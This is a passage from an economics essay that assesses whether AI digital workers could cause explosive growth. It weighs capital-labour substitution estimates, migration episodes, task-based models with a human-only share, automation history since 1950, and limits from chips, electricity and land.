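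In *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020) similarly analysed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. They put the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87 and rejected the Cobb-Douglas form throughout. Most of their estimates for individual industries did not differ significantly from the whole-economy estimate, so the result doesn't seem to come from a few unusual sectors.

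The two reviews disagree about why estimates vary. Knoblach and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to researchers' assumptions about technological change, whereas Gechert and colleagues find that those assumptions make little systematic difference. Economists have to make an assumption about either technology or substitution because the two can look the same in the data. If firms buy more machines per worker while wages are rising, they may be responding to wages, or the machines may have improved.

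The range of elasticities from 0.45 to 0.87 is too wide to settle whether rapid growth can last. With capital fixed and an elasticity of 0.45, growth stays above 30% a year for one year and output rises 1.9-fold. At 0.87, growth stays above 30% for 3.6 years, output rises more than sevenfold, and the ceiling on output (over 3,000-fold) is too high to matter in practice.

Erdil and Besiroglu cite this range elsewhere in their paper. They use it to judge how badly tasks that AI can't do would hold back the rest of the economy, and they treat values well below it as implausible. But their digital-worker model uses a σ of 1, which is above the range. With a σ within the range, the model would have given a shorter burst of growth and a lower long-run rate.

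### Newer estimates

Later work has mostly confirmed that σ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti report that Oberfield and Raval (2021) estimate it at 0.5 to 0.7, and that Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity*, estimates it at around 0.4 to 0.5. Young's estimate includes the materials and services that firms buy from each other as a third input.

Jones and Tonetti also offer a check that doesn't need a regression, based on the share of income in private American business that goes to the owners of computers and other information technology. Computing power has grown enormously and its price has fallen sharply. If it could easily replace other inputs, its owners would be receiving a growing share of income. Their share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, which suggests that other inputs limit the value of extra computing power. The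 comparison is relevant because digital workers would run on the same kind of hardware, but it covers a period when computers did a limited range of jobs. The pattern might change if computers could suddenly do all jobs.

Most of these studies treat capital as a single input, although a data centre and an apartment building relate to labour in different ways. Jerbashian, in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, separates the types of capital using data from a panel of European countries. He finds that information technology and intellectual property together have a σ above 1 with respect to labour, so firms can easily use them in place of workers, while traditional capital has a σ below 1. This fits the digital-worker model fairly well, because there the hardware replaces people and other capital runs short. But it counts against the assumption that workers,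 human or digital, could do without that other capital.

### What can change in a few years

Erdil and Besiroglu's claim is about the transition to AI work, and σ is likely to be lowest in the first few years of it. Firms choose a way of working when they build a plant, and the number of people who can usefully work there is largely fixed until they rebuild it. If ordinary capital wears out at 5% a year and owners replace it, about 77% of it will still be equipment designed for an economy with expensive labour after five years.

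The evidence supports this. Gechert and colleagues find that studies measuring short-run responses give estimates about 0.4 lower than long-run ones. Subtracting that from an average of 0.5 gives a short-run σ of about 0.1, which means that firms use capital and labour in nearly fixed proportions. At that value, adding workers alone could raise output by at most 14%. That figure is probably too pessimistic here, because short-run studies measure how firms respond within a few months or years to wage changes of a few per cent, which give them little reason to reorganise a factory. When labour becomes almost free, firms gain much more from reorganising, and digital workers could help to plan it.

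Another difficulty is that researchers estimate σ from modest changes in capital per worker, usually increases, since rich countries have been accumulating capital for as long as the statistics go back. The frozen-capital calculation applies these estimates to a workforce eight or 60 times as large, and σ may not stay the same over such a large change. Growiec and Mućk (2015) developed production functions in which σ changes with the ratio of capital to labour and estimated them on post-war American data, so the assumption of a constant σ can at least be tested.

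If σ falls when capital becomes scarce, the ceiling will be lower than the table shows. Evidence from poor countries, where workers have little equipment, might show whether that happens. Gechert and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that workers and machines replace each other less easily there, but they find no systematic difference between developing countries and others in the estimates they collected. The data also can't rule out that σ rises when labour is extremely cheap, since companies have never had a reason to look for ways to use so much labour.

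### When a country suddenly gains workers

Large waves of migration are closer to the digital-worker scenario than ordinary price changes are, because the workforce grows before anyone has built more offices and factories for it. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to population growth through immigration. They note that if the newcomers have the same mix of skills as everyone else, wages return to their old level once the capital for the larger population is in place. This section is about what happens before that capital is built.

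The best-known immigration surges were fairly small. The Mariel boatlift of 1980 brought roughly 125,000 Cubans to the United States and enlarged Miami's workforce by about 7%. About 900,000 people moved from Algeria to France in 1962, but they added less than 2% to the French workforce. Emigration from the Soviet Union was proportionally larger, raising Israel's population by roughly 12% in the first half of the 1990s.

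The effect on output of even a 12% increase in workers reveals almost nothing about σ. If capital is fixed, output rises by 8.3% when σ is 1 and by 8.1% when it is 0.5, and no statistical agency could detect that difference in a country absorbing hundreds of thousands of people. Wages are more informative, since they should fall by 3.3% when σ is 1 and by 6.8% when it is 0.5. But capital doesn't stay fixed, and wages also depend on the newcomers' skills and the state of the local economy. Economists still disagree about whether the wages of Miami's least educated workers fell much or not at all.

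The Israeli case is more informative about how fast capital can catch up. Wages of existing residents fell during the peak of immigration in 1990 and 1991, while the return on capital rose. Investment then boomed, and wages had recovered by about 1997. A small, open country took roughly six years to build the capital for 12% more workers, and it borrowed much of the money abroad, which the whole world can't do. But returns in Israel rose only modestly. In the transition with a σ of 0.5, they would rise more than sixfold, from less than nine cents on the dollar to 56, so investors would have a much stronger reason to build quickly.

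Immigrants also differ from digital workers. They need homes, schools and roads, which take up part of the new investment, but they spend their wages in local shops, which raises demand along with supply, and they can do physical work from the day they arrive. Some of these differences help growth and others hold it back. Even without them, a 12% increase in labour would provide little evidence about the effects of an eightfold one. The migration cases suggest that an economy can absorb a moderate influx of workers without much disruption, but not whether output would stop rising after the third or fourth doubling of labour.

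### Digital workers need no offices

The difference that most favours fast growth is that an AI system doing accounts or writing software needs no desk, parking space or heating, and its price already includes its hardware. If some of today's capital serves only to accommodate people at work, adding digital workers can't make that part scarce, and the estimates of σ, which come from human workers, overstate the shortage.

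As a rough illustration, suppose that a third of ordinary capital only accommodates human workers and earns the same return as the rest. A digital worker then replaces both the person and the office, so the capital that can run short earns 20% of output instead of 30%. With a σ of 0.5 between this remaining capital and everything else, the ceiling on output rises from 3.3 to 5 times its initial level. Growth stays above 0.3 for 1.6 years instead of 1.2, and output triples in those 1.6 years.

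The effect on long-run growth is larger. At $15,000 per digital worker and a saving rate of 20%, long-run growth rises from 11% to about 20% a year. If digital workers are free, the limit on growth rises from 19% to 43% a year, so lasting explosive growth becomes possible in principle. Growth rises because the economy gets more output from each dollar of the capital it still needs, and because it no longer spends savings on offices as it grows.

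The benefit is greatest in work that only involves handling information. A software company could expand a great deal with only more chips. A hospital could also use digital workers for diagnosis, scheduling and billing, but its output would soon be limited by its beds, scanners and operating theatres, and by the people or robots available to use them. If most of the extra output came from software and similar services, σ could be higher for digital workers than for any workforce in the historical data, but only while people wanted those services instead of more beds, houses and cars.

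## Tasks that AI workers cannot do

The growth rates calculated so far are based on the assumption that digital workers can replace people in every job. But a hospital with enough scanners and any number of AI doctors may still need a person to lift a patient out of bed, sign a prescription or calm a frightened child. The human-only share, f, is the fraction of tasks that AI systems can't do or aren't allowed to do. Its effect on growth depends on how much the rest of the economy needs those tasks and on whether people can move into them.

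### Output made of many tasks

Economists often describe production as a list of tasks, such as growing food, driving lorries and keeping accounts. The task elasticity, ε, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If ε is below 1, tasks are complements, so a shortage of one limits how much the others add to output. For example, a company that lacks lorry drivers gains little from doing more accounting.

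The surge argument of Erdil and Besiroglu uses a model of this kind. Number the tasks from 0 to 1, and let I_i be the amount of work that goes into task i. The combined effect of all this work, or effective labour, is

$$M=\left(\int_0^1 I_i^{\frac{\varepsilon-1}{\varepsilon}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon-1}}.$$

Without AI, L people do best to spread themselves evenly, so every task gets L and M equals L. Now suppose that AI systems take over all tasks except a share f, and that the supply of digital workers is unlimited. Because ε is below 1, the exponent inside the integral is negative, and the terms for the automated tasks shrink to zero. Those tasks no longer hold anything back. The L people crowd into the remaining tasks, each of which gets L/f, so that

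$$\frac{M}{L}=\left(f\cdot f^{-\frac{\varepsilon-1}{\varepsilon}}\right)^{\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon-1}}=f^{-\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}}.$$

If f is 10% and ε is 0.5, effective labour rises 100-fold. Having ten times as many people on each remaining task raises it tenfold, and the abundance of everything else raises it tenfold again. Erdil and Besiroglu do not specify the inputs and treat the result as a 100-fold rise in world output. At a growth rate of 0.3 a year, that rise would take about 15 years, so growth would be explosive during the transition unless AI took longer than that to spread.

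Their value of 0.5 comes from the range of estimates for the elasticity between capital and labour, and they write that only a value below about a third would prevent massive gains. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They point out that when wages rise, firms both rebalance their tasks and hand some over to machines. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour include both responses, so the elasticity between tasks alone must be lower. That is a good reason to prefer 0.3, but with f at 10%, effective labour would still rise 27-fold at that value. It would rise tenfold even if the economy needed all tasks in fixed proportions.

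### Enough AI workers, and people who can move

The 100-fold figure rests on the idealised assumptions that the supply of AI workers is unlimited and that people immediately move into the remaining tasks and do them as well as anyone.

If digital workers are scarce, human-only tasks don't matter at first. As long as people make up at least a share f of all workers, they can cover the human-only tasks while digital workers cover the rest, and every task gets the same amount of work. With f at 10%, this holds until digital workers outnumber people by nine to one. Effective labour has then grown tenfold, the same as if AI could do every task. After that, extra digital workers add less and less. With 60 of them for every person, effective labour is 43 times its initial level, compared with 61 times if AI could do every task.

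If the digital workforce kept doubling every ten months from 10 million in early 2026, it would outnumber human workers nine to one only in late 2035. If only humans could do 10% of tasks, growth on that path would therefore not slow for almost a decade. A human-only share of 50% would start to slow growth in early 2033, when there would be as many digital workers as human ones. In the Cobb-Douglas case, digital workers' contribution to annual output growth would then fall from 29 percentage points to 18 within a year, instead of rising to 40. A share of 50% would thus hardly affect the start of the transition, but it would end the acceleration just before growth became explosive.

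The assumption that people move freely is harder to defend. In the 50% example, everyone would have to be doing human-only tasks by 2033, so half of the world's workers would have to change jobs within seven years. Accountants would have to become good nurses and electricians. If people whose tasks AI took over stopped working instead, the gain would shrink by a factor of 1/f. With f at 10%, effective labour would rise tenfold instead of 100-fold, or 2.7-fold instead of 27-fold if the task elasticity were 0.3.

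Epoch AI's model *GATE* lets users assume either that displaced workers move smoothly to tasks that AI can't yet do or that they leave the labour force permanently. Cases in between are harder to model, because workers would have to consider how soon AI might take over their next job as well.

### Fixed capital and the human-only share

Effective labour still needs machines and buildings. The new calculations in the table assume a task elasticity of 0.5 and an unlimited supply of digital workers. The last two columns assume that people move freely and that the stock of ordinary capital is fixed.

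| Human-only share | Rise in effective labour if people move | Rise in effective labour if displaced people stop working | Output with frozen capital, σ = 1 | Output with frozen capital, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4-fold | 2-fold | 2.6-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 30% | 11-fold | 3.3-fold | 5.4-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 10% | 100-fold | 10-fold | 25-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 3% | 1,100-fold | 33-fold | 136-fold | 3.3-fold |

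In the Cobb-Douglas case, the 100-fold gain in effective labour raises output 25-fold, which would mean explosive growth if it happened within about 11 years. If σ is 0.5, output rises only 3.3-fold, and the transition would have to take less than four years for growth to be explosive. At that value, lowering the human-only share from 30% to 3% adds very little, because output is already close to the most that fixed capital allows. Better AI would then speed up growth only if people also built more machines.

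Scarce capital also affects the wages of people doing the remaining tasks. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages can fall even before AI can do every task, if automation spreads so fast that capital can't keep up and labour becomes too abundant. In the table's example, with f at 10% and capital frozen, wages would rise 25-fold if σ were 1 but fall by almost 90% if σ were 0.5, even though people would still be essential.

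Most of the income would go to the owners of machines and buildings. A dollar of ordinary capital would earn about 91 cents a year, up from less than nine cents. Investors would have a strong reason to build, so the 3.3-fold rise is better seen as the start of an investment boom than the end of growth.

### Why the gains arrive late

Suppose AI takes over 5% of the original tasks every year, people move freely between tasks and capital is no constraint. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output grows at 10% a year at first and at 20% after ten years. By then AI does half of all tasks, and output has grown fourfold. Growth passes 30% in the fourteenth year, and output grows another 25-fold between the tenth year and the eighteenth, when 10% of tasks are left for people.

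Automation proceeds at a constant pace in this example, but growth accelerates because each newly automated task frees people to work on a shrinking list of others. Automating another 5% of all tasks frees a tenth of human labour when 50% of tasks remain, and half of it when 10% remain. Jones similarly writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can accelerate only once the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that machines do badly, are gone.

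With frozen capital and a σ of 0.5, growth under the same schedule never exceeds 8% a year, because effective labour grows fastest at the end, when extra labour adds least to output. The surge argument therefore depends even more than the digital-worker argument on capital expanding during the last years of automation.

### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti study how quickly machines have taken over tasks in American business since 1950, using a model in which either people or machines do each task, whichever is cheaper. As machines improve, a firm switches when a machine costs the same as a person, so the switch itself saves nothing. The benefit comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the person would have.

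This gives a simple formula for the growth of total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that more workers and more capital don't explain:

productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people).

Baseline growth is productivity growth from people's own improvement and everything else unrelated to automation. Productivity in private business grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, and Jones and Tonetti estimate that baseline growth was at most −0.1% a year. Given an average capital share of 35%, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. By this estimate, automation produced nearly all productivity growth.

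They estimate that at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared if the list of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950 while the machines doing them kept improving at the same speed. Better machines would have added output in tasks where it was already plentiful, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero. It actually rose to 42% because machines kept taking over new tasks.

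These estimates are less reliable than they look because the share of automated tasks comes from a language model. Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. It estimated that the share of automated tasks in private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate were half as high, the minimum advantage of machines over people would be 0.1 percentage points instead of 3.6. The finding that growth required continual automation is also weaker if the task elasticity is 0.1 instead of 0.3, in which case freezing automation would have eliminated at least 57% of productivity growth.

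*Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a February 2026 talk, attributes around half of past growth to automation. The version with the 87% figure dates from late March and carries a warning that the numbers may change. The conclusion that automation was important is more secure than any of the percentages.

Automation also strains capital, because the existing stock has to cover more tasks and each task gets less. In their accounting, Jones and Tonetti find that the measured productivity of capital fell by 1.0% a year, while that of labour rose by 2.3%. AI would have to share savings with other equipment in the same way, but over a much shorter period.

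### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In one simulation, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have across American business. In the other, machines everywhere improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as they have in the computer industry.

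If past patterns continue, growth rises from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether AI eventually does every task or leaves 3% of tasks to people forever. But if some tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at them, which the authors put at 0.5% a year.

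In the fast version, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If machines can eventually do every task, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Infinite income is impossible and marks the point where the model breaks down, but the date is informative. Slides from May 2026 for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* give a newer growth figure of 13% for 2040. Even if every part of the economy progressed as fast as the computer industry, growth would stay well below 30% through 2040.

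The long-run growth rate is far less certain than the slow start. In the version based on past patterns, growth eventually settles at 19% a year if the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. This rate depends on the feedback between output and ideas, which Jones and Tonetti summarise in a single number, here 0.95. The same formula would give 9% a year if the number were 0.90 and 32% if it were 0.97, and growth would accelerate without limit if it were above 1. Seventy years of data are not enough to estimate the number that precisely.

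### What unlimited software would add

Jones illustrates the effect of weak links with software. Software makes up about 2% of American output. If AI could produce unlimited amounts of it tomorrow, Americans would be only about 2% richer, because they would soon run short of everything that software can't replace. Jones and Tonetti give the general formula for unlimited output of tasks that account for a share s of income:

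$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y}=\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}.$$

The gain is 2% if the task elasticity is 0.5 and less than 1% if it is 0.3. They also apply the formula to all work that people could do on a computer, which they take to be a third of output. At an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited AI labour in all of that work would raise output by less than a fifth.

This formula is the one for displaced people who stop working, with a share of income in place of a share of tasks, so it leaves out the gain from displaced people doing other work. If the displaced half of the workforce moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, output would rise by about 48% instead. At an elasticity of 0.5, output would double instead of rising by half. These are still one-off gains, far below the 100-fold rise, because two thirds of the economy remains unautomated.

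The 2% figure is thus a fair estimate of the short-run effect of better software alone, with everything else unchanged. We can infer little from it about AI systems that can do most jobs. It is also based on what people spend on software now, and a firm with unlimited software might replace other purchases in ways it has never had a reason to look for.

### Is the past a good guide?

Automation has historically been much slower than the surge argument requires. At the historical rate of 1.7% of remaining tasks a year, machines would need about 135 years to take over 90% of what people still do, and at the computer industry's 4.2%, about 55 years. To do so within 15 years, they would have to take over about 15% of the remaining tasks every year, nine times the historical rate. The main disagreement is whether AI can raise the rate that much.

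In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey finds the model reasonable as an account of the past but doubts that it will change the minds of people who expect rapid growth. Its parameters come from decades of data, and he thinks evidence from the last three to five years should lead economists to revise them. The data that Jones and Tonetti use end in 2017 for most individual industries and in 2023 for private business, so they could hardly reflect any effect of AI systems that write software.

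Coey also expects companies to direct research at bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks together, but a real company would work hardest on whichever task was most expensive. Jones notes in his slides that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce. Such research probably speeds up the automation of tasks that have merely been neglected, but money may not help much when nobody knows how to build the machine. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years since the American government held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005.

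He also suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment. In the existing model, investment can already increase the number of machines, so a separate stock of digital workers changes the outcome only if they can do tasks that machines can't. Adding them is another way of assuming that f is small. The suggestion is still useful because it shows that evidence on whether AI systems learn whole jobs or take over one task at a time would settle the question.

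Historically, many tasks have been slow to automate. That may not happen again if AI systems can learn new tasks as generally as people do. Past machines did one thing, so engineers had to design a new one for every task. A system that learned from instructions and practice could take over many tasks soon after the first few. People who expect such systems, including capable robots, by about 2030 therefore expect growth of 30% or more by 2040. They think the task elasticity hardly matters, because human labour will no longer limit output. This argument is plausible for office work, but for physical work it depends on robots that don't yet exist in large numbers.

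Research could also overcome bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues (2026) in which growth can then accelerate without limit.

Coey also suggests that AI may help people with bottleneck tasks instead of replacing them. If AI help doubled the effective work people do on human-only tasks, for example by letting a nurse care for twice as many patients, the limit on effective labour would double. This would raise the 100-fold figure to 200-fold without reducing f. Such help could be especially valuable where laws or customs require a person to be present.

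### Growth tied to computing power

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies an economy in which computers can do every kind of work, though some tasks take far more computing power than others. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for continued growth, from supplementary work. If the quantity of bottleneck work stayed fixed while output grew without limit, its price would also grow without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and delivering goods. People may highly value supplementary work, such as the arts, hospitality or legal judgments, but its quantity can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows.

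He shows that if computing power keeps growing, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. Suppose that computers did some bottleneck tasks and people did the others. Computers would produce more and more of their part, while the human part stayed the same. At some point, it would be more valuable to move some computing power into the tasks that people were doing. When all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

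$$Y=a\,(Q+\text{computing power that would replace all human workers}),$$

where Q is the economy's total computing power and a is the output from each unit of it. Human and computer work now simply add up. As Q grows, the human part becomes negligible, and output grows at the same rate as computing power. If computers also do research, output grows faster than computing power. With the figure of 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu use for the returns to research, output would grow 1.32 times as fast.

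Tasks that only humans can do therefore do not hold back growth if they are supplementary. In the model behind the 100-fold gain, however, every task is a bottleneck because the task elasticity is below 1. An economy with too few electricians may be unable to build data centres, but one with too few waiters can still grow, even if people value a human waiter. The disagreement about f is therefore also about which tasks belong on the list.

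Restrepo takes the growth of computing power, Q, as given, which matters when capital is scarce. He describes Q as a bundle of energy and computing resources that, where necessary, also controls machines for physical work. If the bundle includes robots, factories and power stations, it can't grow faster than the slowest-growing of them for long. His result shows that people need not hold back growth forever, but not that growth will be fast.

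In one of his two versions of the transition, computing power is scarce and the economy automates tasks gradually, starting for each kind of worker with the tasks that need the least computing power. In the other, software is the obstacle and computing power is plentiful, so companies automate each task as soon as someone finds out how, and some workers' wages suddenly drop. A sudden surge in output is more likely in the second version. Today's chips could run an estimated tens or hundreds of millions of AI workers, so computing power would probably soon become scarce if complete digital workers arrived now.

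*GATE* combines both constraints, because more computing power lets its AI systems take over more tasks and use more digital workers on each one. Users choose how easily AI and human work replace each other, how costly it is to expand capital quickly and how much computing power full automation requires. They can also add an input that investment can't increase, such as land. The model therefore produces a range of growth paths that depend on these settings.

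Some of the model's assumptions favour fast growth. An imaginary planner chooses investment to maximise the long-run value of consumption. In the standard version, the planner knows exactly how much computing power automation will take. Real investors don't know this, and an optional setting lets users account for this uncertainty. On the other hand, productivity improves only through AI. The list of tasks is also fixed, although new tasks that only people can do could appear, as they often have before.

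### Which tasks stay human

AI systems may be unable to do some tasks for decades. Jones and Tonetti suggest as examples helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. All four involve a changing environment and either other people or awkward physical work. They cite the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that machines tend to struggle with what people find easy, because evolution optimised our ability to walk, see and handle objects over millions of years.

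Predictions about which jobs AI will replace often fail because they consider only a job's most visible task. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* recalls that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do much more than read scans. Jones argues that if AI took over 75% of a job's tasks, the people who did the rest could become more valuable. But this would not protect workers whose tasks AI can do completely, such as taxi drivers.

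Laws can keep people in jobs that AI could do. Erdil and Besiroglu mention rules that would forbid AI in courtrooms or hospitals without adequate human supervision. They think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because the potential gains give governments and companies strong incentives to weaken or evade the rules. They cite Britain, which tried to keep its industrial technology at home from the 1780s to the 1840s by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machines. Smugglers took both abroad anyway, and the government repealed the policies.

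That example is weaker evidence about professional licensing. The British bans tried to stop knowledge from crossing borders, while a rule that only doctors may sign prescriptions governs something done openly in every hospital. Such rules have lasted for generations. A country that abolished them might grow faster, and others might follow, but this would take years, and growth is explosive only if the transition is quick.

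Supervision and liability may keep more people in work than outright bans do. A company that uses AI to write contracts still needs someone to check them and take responsibility for mistakes. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a stress test of rapid AI adoption, assumes that AI can do 60% of tasks and that 80% of those are worth handing over after the costs of checking, quality control, liability and integration. AI would then do at most about 48% of all tasks. The 60% and 80% figures are scenario assumptions, not measurements. If the remaining 52% of tasks were reserved for people and the task elasticity were 0.5, effective labour would rise 3.7-fold. With capital frozen, output would rise 2.5-fold in the Cobb-Douglas case and twofold if σ were 0.5.

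People may also prefer that humans do some tasks. Jones expects that we may choose to value experiences involving people, such as art, music and sport. Restrepo thinks AI could overcome even a strong preference for humans if it offered enough in return. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available, never tires and knows the patient perfectly, and he doubts that many patients would insist on a human. He concedes that such a system might need too much computing power to be practical. Parents choosing a kindergarten may be harder to persuade than patients, because they are partly paying for the company of other people.

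Preferences for human services affect growth mainly through prices. If goods made by AI became very cheap, human services would become relatively expensive, and people would spend a growing share of their income on them. Statisticians would then give these services, whose output was barely growing, more weight when measuring growth. A strong preference for them could slow measured growth even if factories were producing many times more than before.

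### More code than releases

Software development is a useful test because AI systems are already good at writing code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Programmers still have to decide what to build, combine the pieces, test the result and persuade someone to approve it.

The task model can reproduce this gap. If coding makes up about 36% of the work behind a release, a task elasticity of 0.5 implies that 2.8 times as much code leads to 30% more releases. On the same assumptions, even unlimited code would raise releases by only 56% unless programmers also moved to the other tasks. The 36% is chosen to fit the figures, so this is an illustration, not a measurement.

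He and colleagues (2026) report that pull requests doubled at a company that required its staff to use AI. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for others to review, so reviewers had twice as much to check. The increase shows that a company can quickly change how its staff work, but not whether customers got better software.

Both results come from tools that mostly assist people with one part of their job, so they would be a poor guide to digital workers that could also test, review and publish their own code. They are better evidence about the next few years. Companies that have bought AI for the easiest task now have a reason to automate the tasks that slow them down. How fast releases catch up with the amount of code written will be an early sign of whether f is falling.

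## Limits on chips, power and land

Even if AI systems could do every task, companies would still have to make the chips that run them and find the electricity to power them. A shortage of chips or power stations slows the growth of the digital workforce, but people can end it by investing in more of them. Investment can't increase the supply of a fixed factor like land, which therefore slows the whole economy permanently unless people find ways to need less of it.

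### A $4 trillion order

No industry could fill the American example's first-year order of 267 million digital workers for $4 trillion. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year on all projects. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), world spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis-2Q26* (2026) implies that manufacturers will make AI servers worth more than $460 billion in 2026. They will ship about 2.8 million of them, 30% more than in 2025.

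Chip supply falls just as far short. Matching the brain estimate of 10^15 operations a second takes about 1.26 H100s at 40% use, so 267 million digital workers would need about 340 million H100-equivalents, 17 times as many as companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If a digital worker costs $63,000, including its share of the data centre, $1 trillion buys about 16 million. Adding that many to the world's 3.5 billion workers raises output by about 0.3%.

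Chip production is growing fast, though. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. The capacity that chip makers add each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Growth in shipments of Google's chips hasn't slowed. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the quarter before, according to Epoch AI.

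If yearly sales kept growing 2.5-fold, they would reach 340 million H100-equivalents in 2029. At that rate, the industry could fill one country's first order in three or four years, and an order from the whole world at the same saving rate by about 2031. If complete digital workers arrived before then, growth could not start at the 104% a year of the frozen-capital calculation, because buyers would be waiting for chips.

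The trend may not last that long. Spending by the large cloud companies has grown about 70% a year, and better chips account for the rest of the growth in computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the industry, partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI calculates that once they can no longer gain share, quadrupling their computing power each year would require total AI spending to more than double each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, doubling alone would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, more than 6% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. So a forecast of explosive growth can't simply assume that the chip trend continues, because after a few years the trend depends on that growth.

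The hourly cost of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in 2026, a sign of some strain on supply. Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely reason for the rise. If the cost of building a digital worker also rose by 30%, growth at a 20% saving rate would fall from 0.30 to 0.25. But rents for existing chips are a poor guide to the cost of new ones, and high rents give manufacturers a reason to expand.

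A chip shortage also shifts savings that can't buy digital workers into machine tools, power lines and buildings. These run short later, so an economy that has to wait for chips would enter the transition with more ordinary capital. The growth surge would come later and be less steep, but it would not necessarily be smaller.

### Power for the digital workforce

Installing chips takes little time. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and weeks by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, so builders have not yet run into trouble with large sites. Electricity is a more likely obstacle. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025 and projects about 950 TWh for 2030, or growth of 14% a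 year.

Computing power can grow faster than electricity use if chips do more with each watt. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents over the same period. The power needed for each H100-equivalent therefore fell from about 1.9 kilowatts to 1.1, which means computing power per watt rose by about 32% a year. The true rate could be noticeably higher or lower because the 0.2 is rounded.

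In the Cobb-Douglas case with other capital fixed, digital workers can push economic growth above 30% a year only if their number grows at least 1.54-fold a year. If electricity grows by 14% a year, efficiency has to improve by 34% a year to reach that number of workers, which is slightly more than better chips alone would provide.

The table extends these trends from 10 million digital workers in early 2026. It assumes each one matches an average human and that electricity keeps growing after 2030 as it does in the agency's projection.

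| What limits computing power | Growth per year | Digital workers equal human workers in | Added to output growth then | Most they could ever add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production on its recent trend | 2.3-fold | 2033 | 29 points | 58 points |
| Projected electricity, with chips 32% more efficient each year | 1.5-fold | 2040 | 14 points | 29 points |
| The same, but AI gets all the extra electricity | 1.7-fold | 2036 | 19 points | 39 points |
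| Projected electricity, better chips, and software that needs half the computation each year | 3-fold | 2031 | 39 points | 77 points |

The third row requires an estimate of how much electricity AI uses now. At OpenAI's 1.1 kilowatts each, the 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025 would use about 160 TWh a year at full power, a third of all data-centre electricity. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) gives a figure of over 10 gigawatts for 15 million, or about 90 TWh a year. From that lower starting point, AI would have more room to grow, and digital workers would equal human workers in 2035.

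Software matters more than anything else in the table. If the computation needed for a task keeps halving every year, as it has for tasks AI could already do, slow growth in electricity supply barely delays the transition. But if complete digital workers always need as much computation as a brain is thought to use, the projected growth in electricity supply would keep economic growth just below the explosive threshold indefinitely.

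The same uncertainty affects estimates of how much power the $4 trillion order would need. By the brain method, 267 million workers would draw about 380 gigawatts, or 3,300 TWh a year, about three quarters of US electricity generation. By the token method, in which each H100 runs about 15 workers, the order would draw about 20 gigawatts, roughly what AI chips used at the start of 2026.

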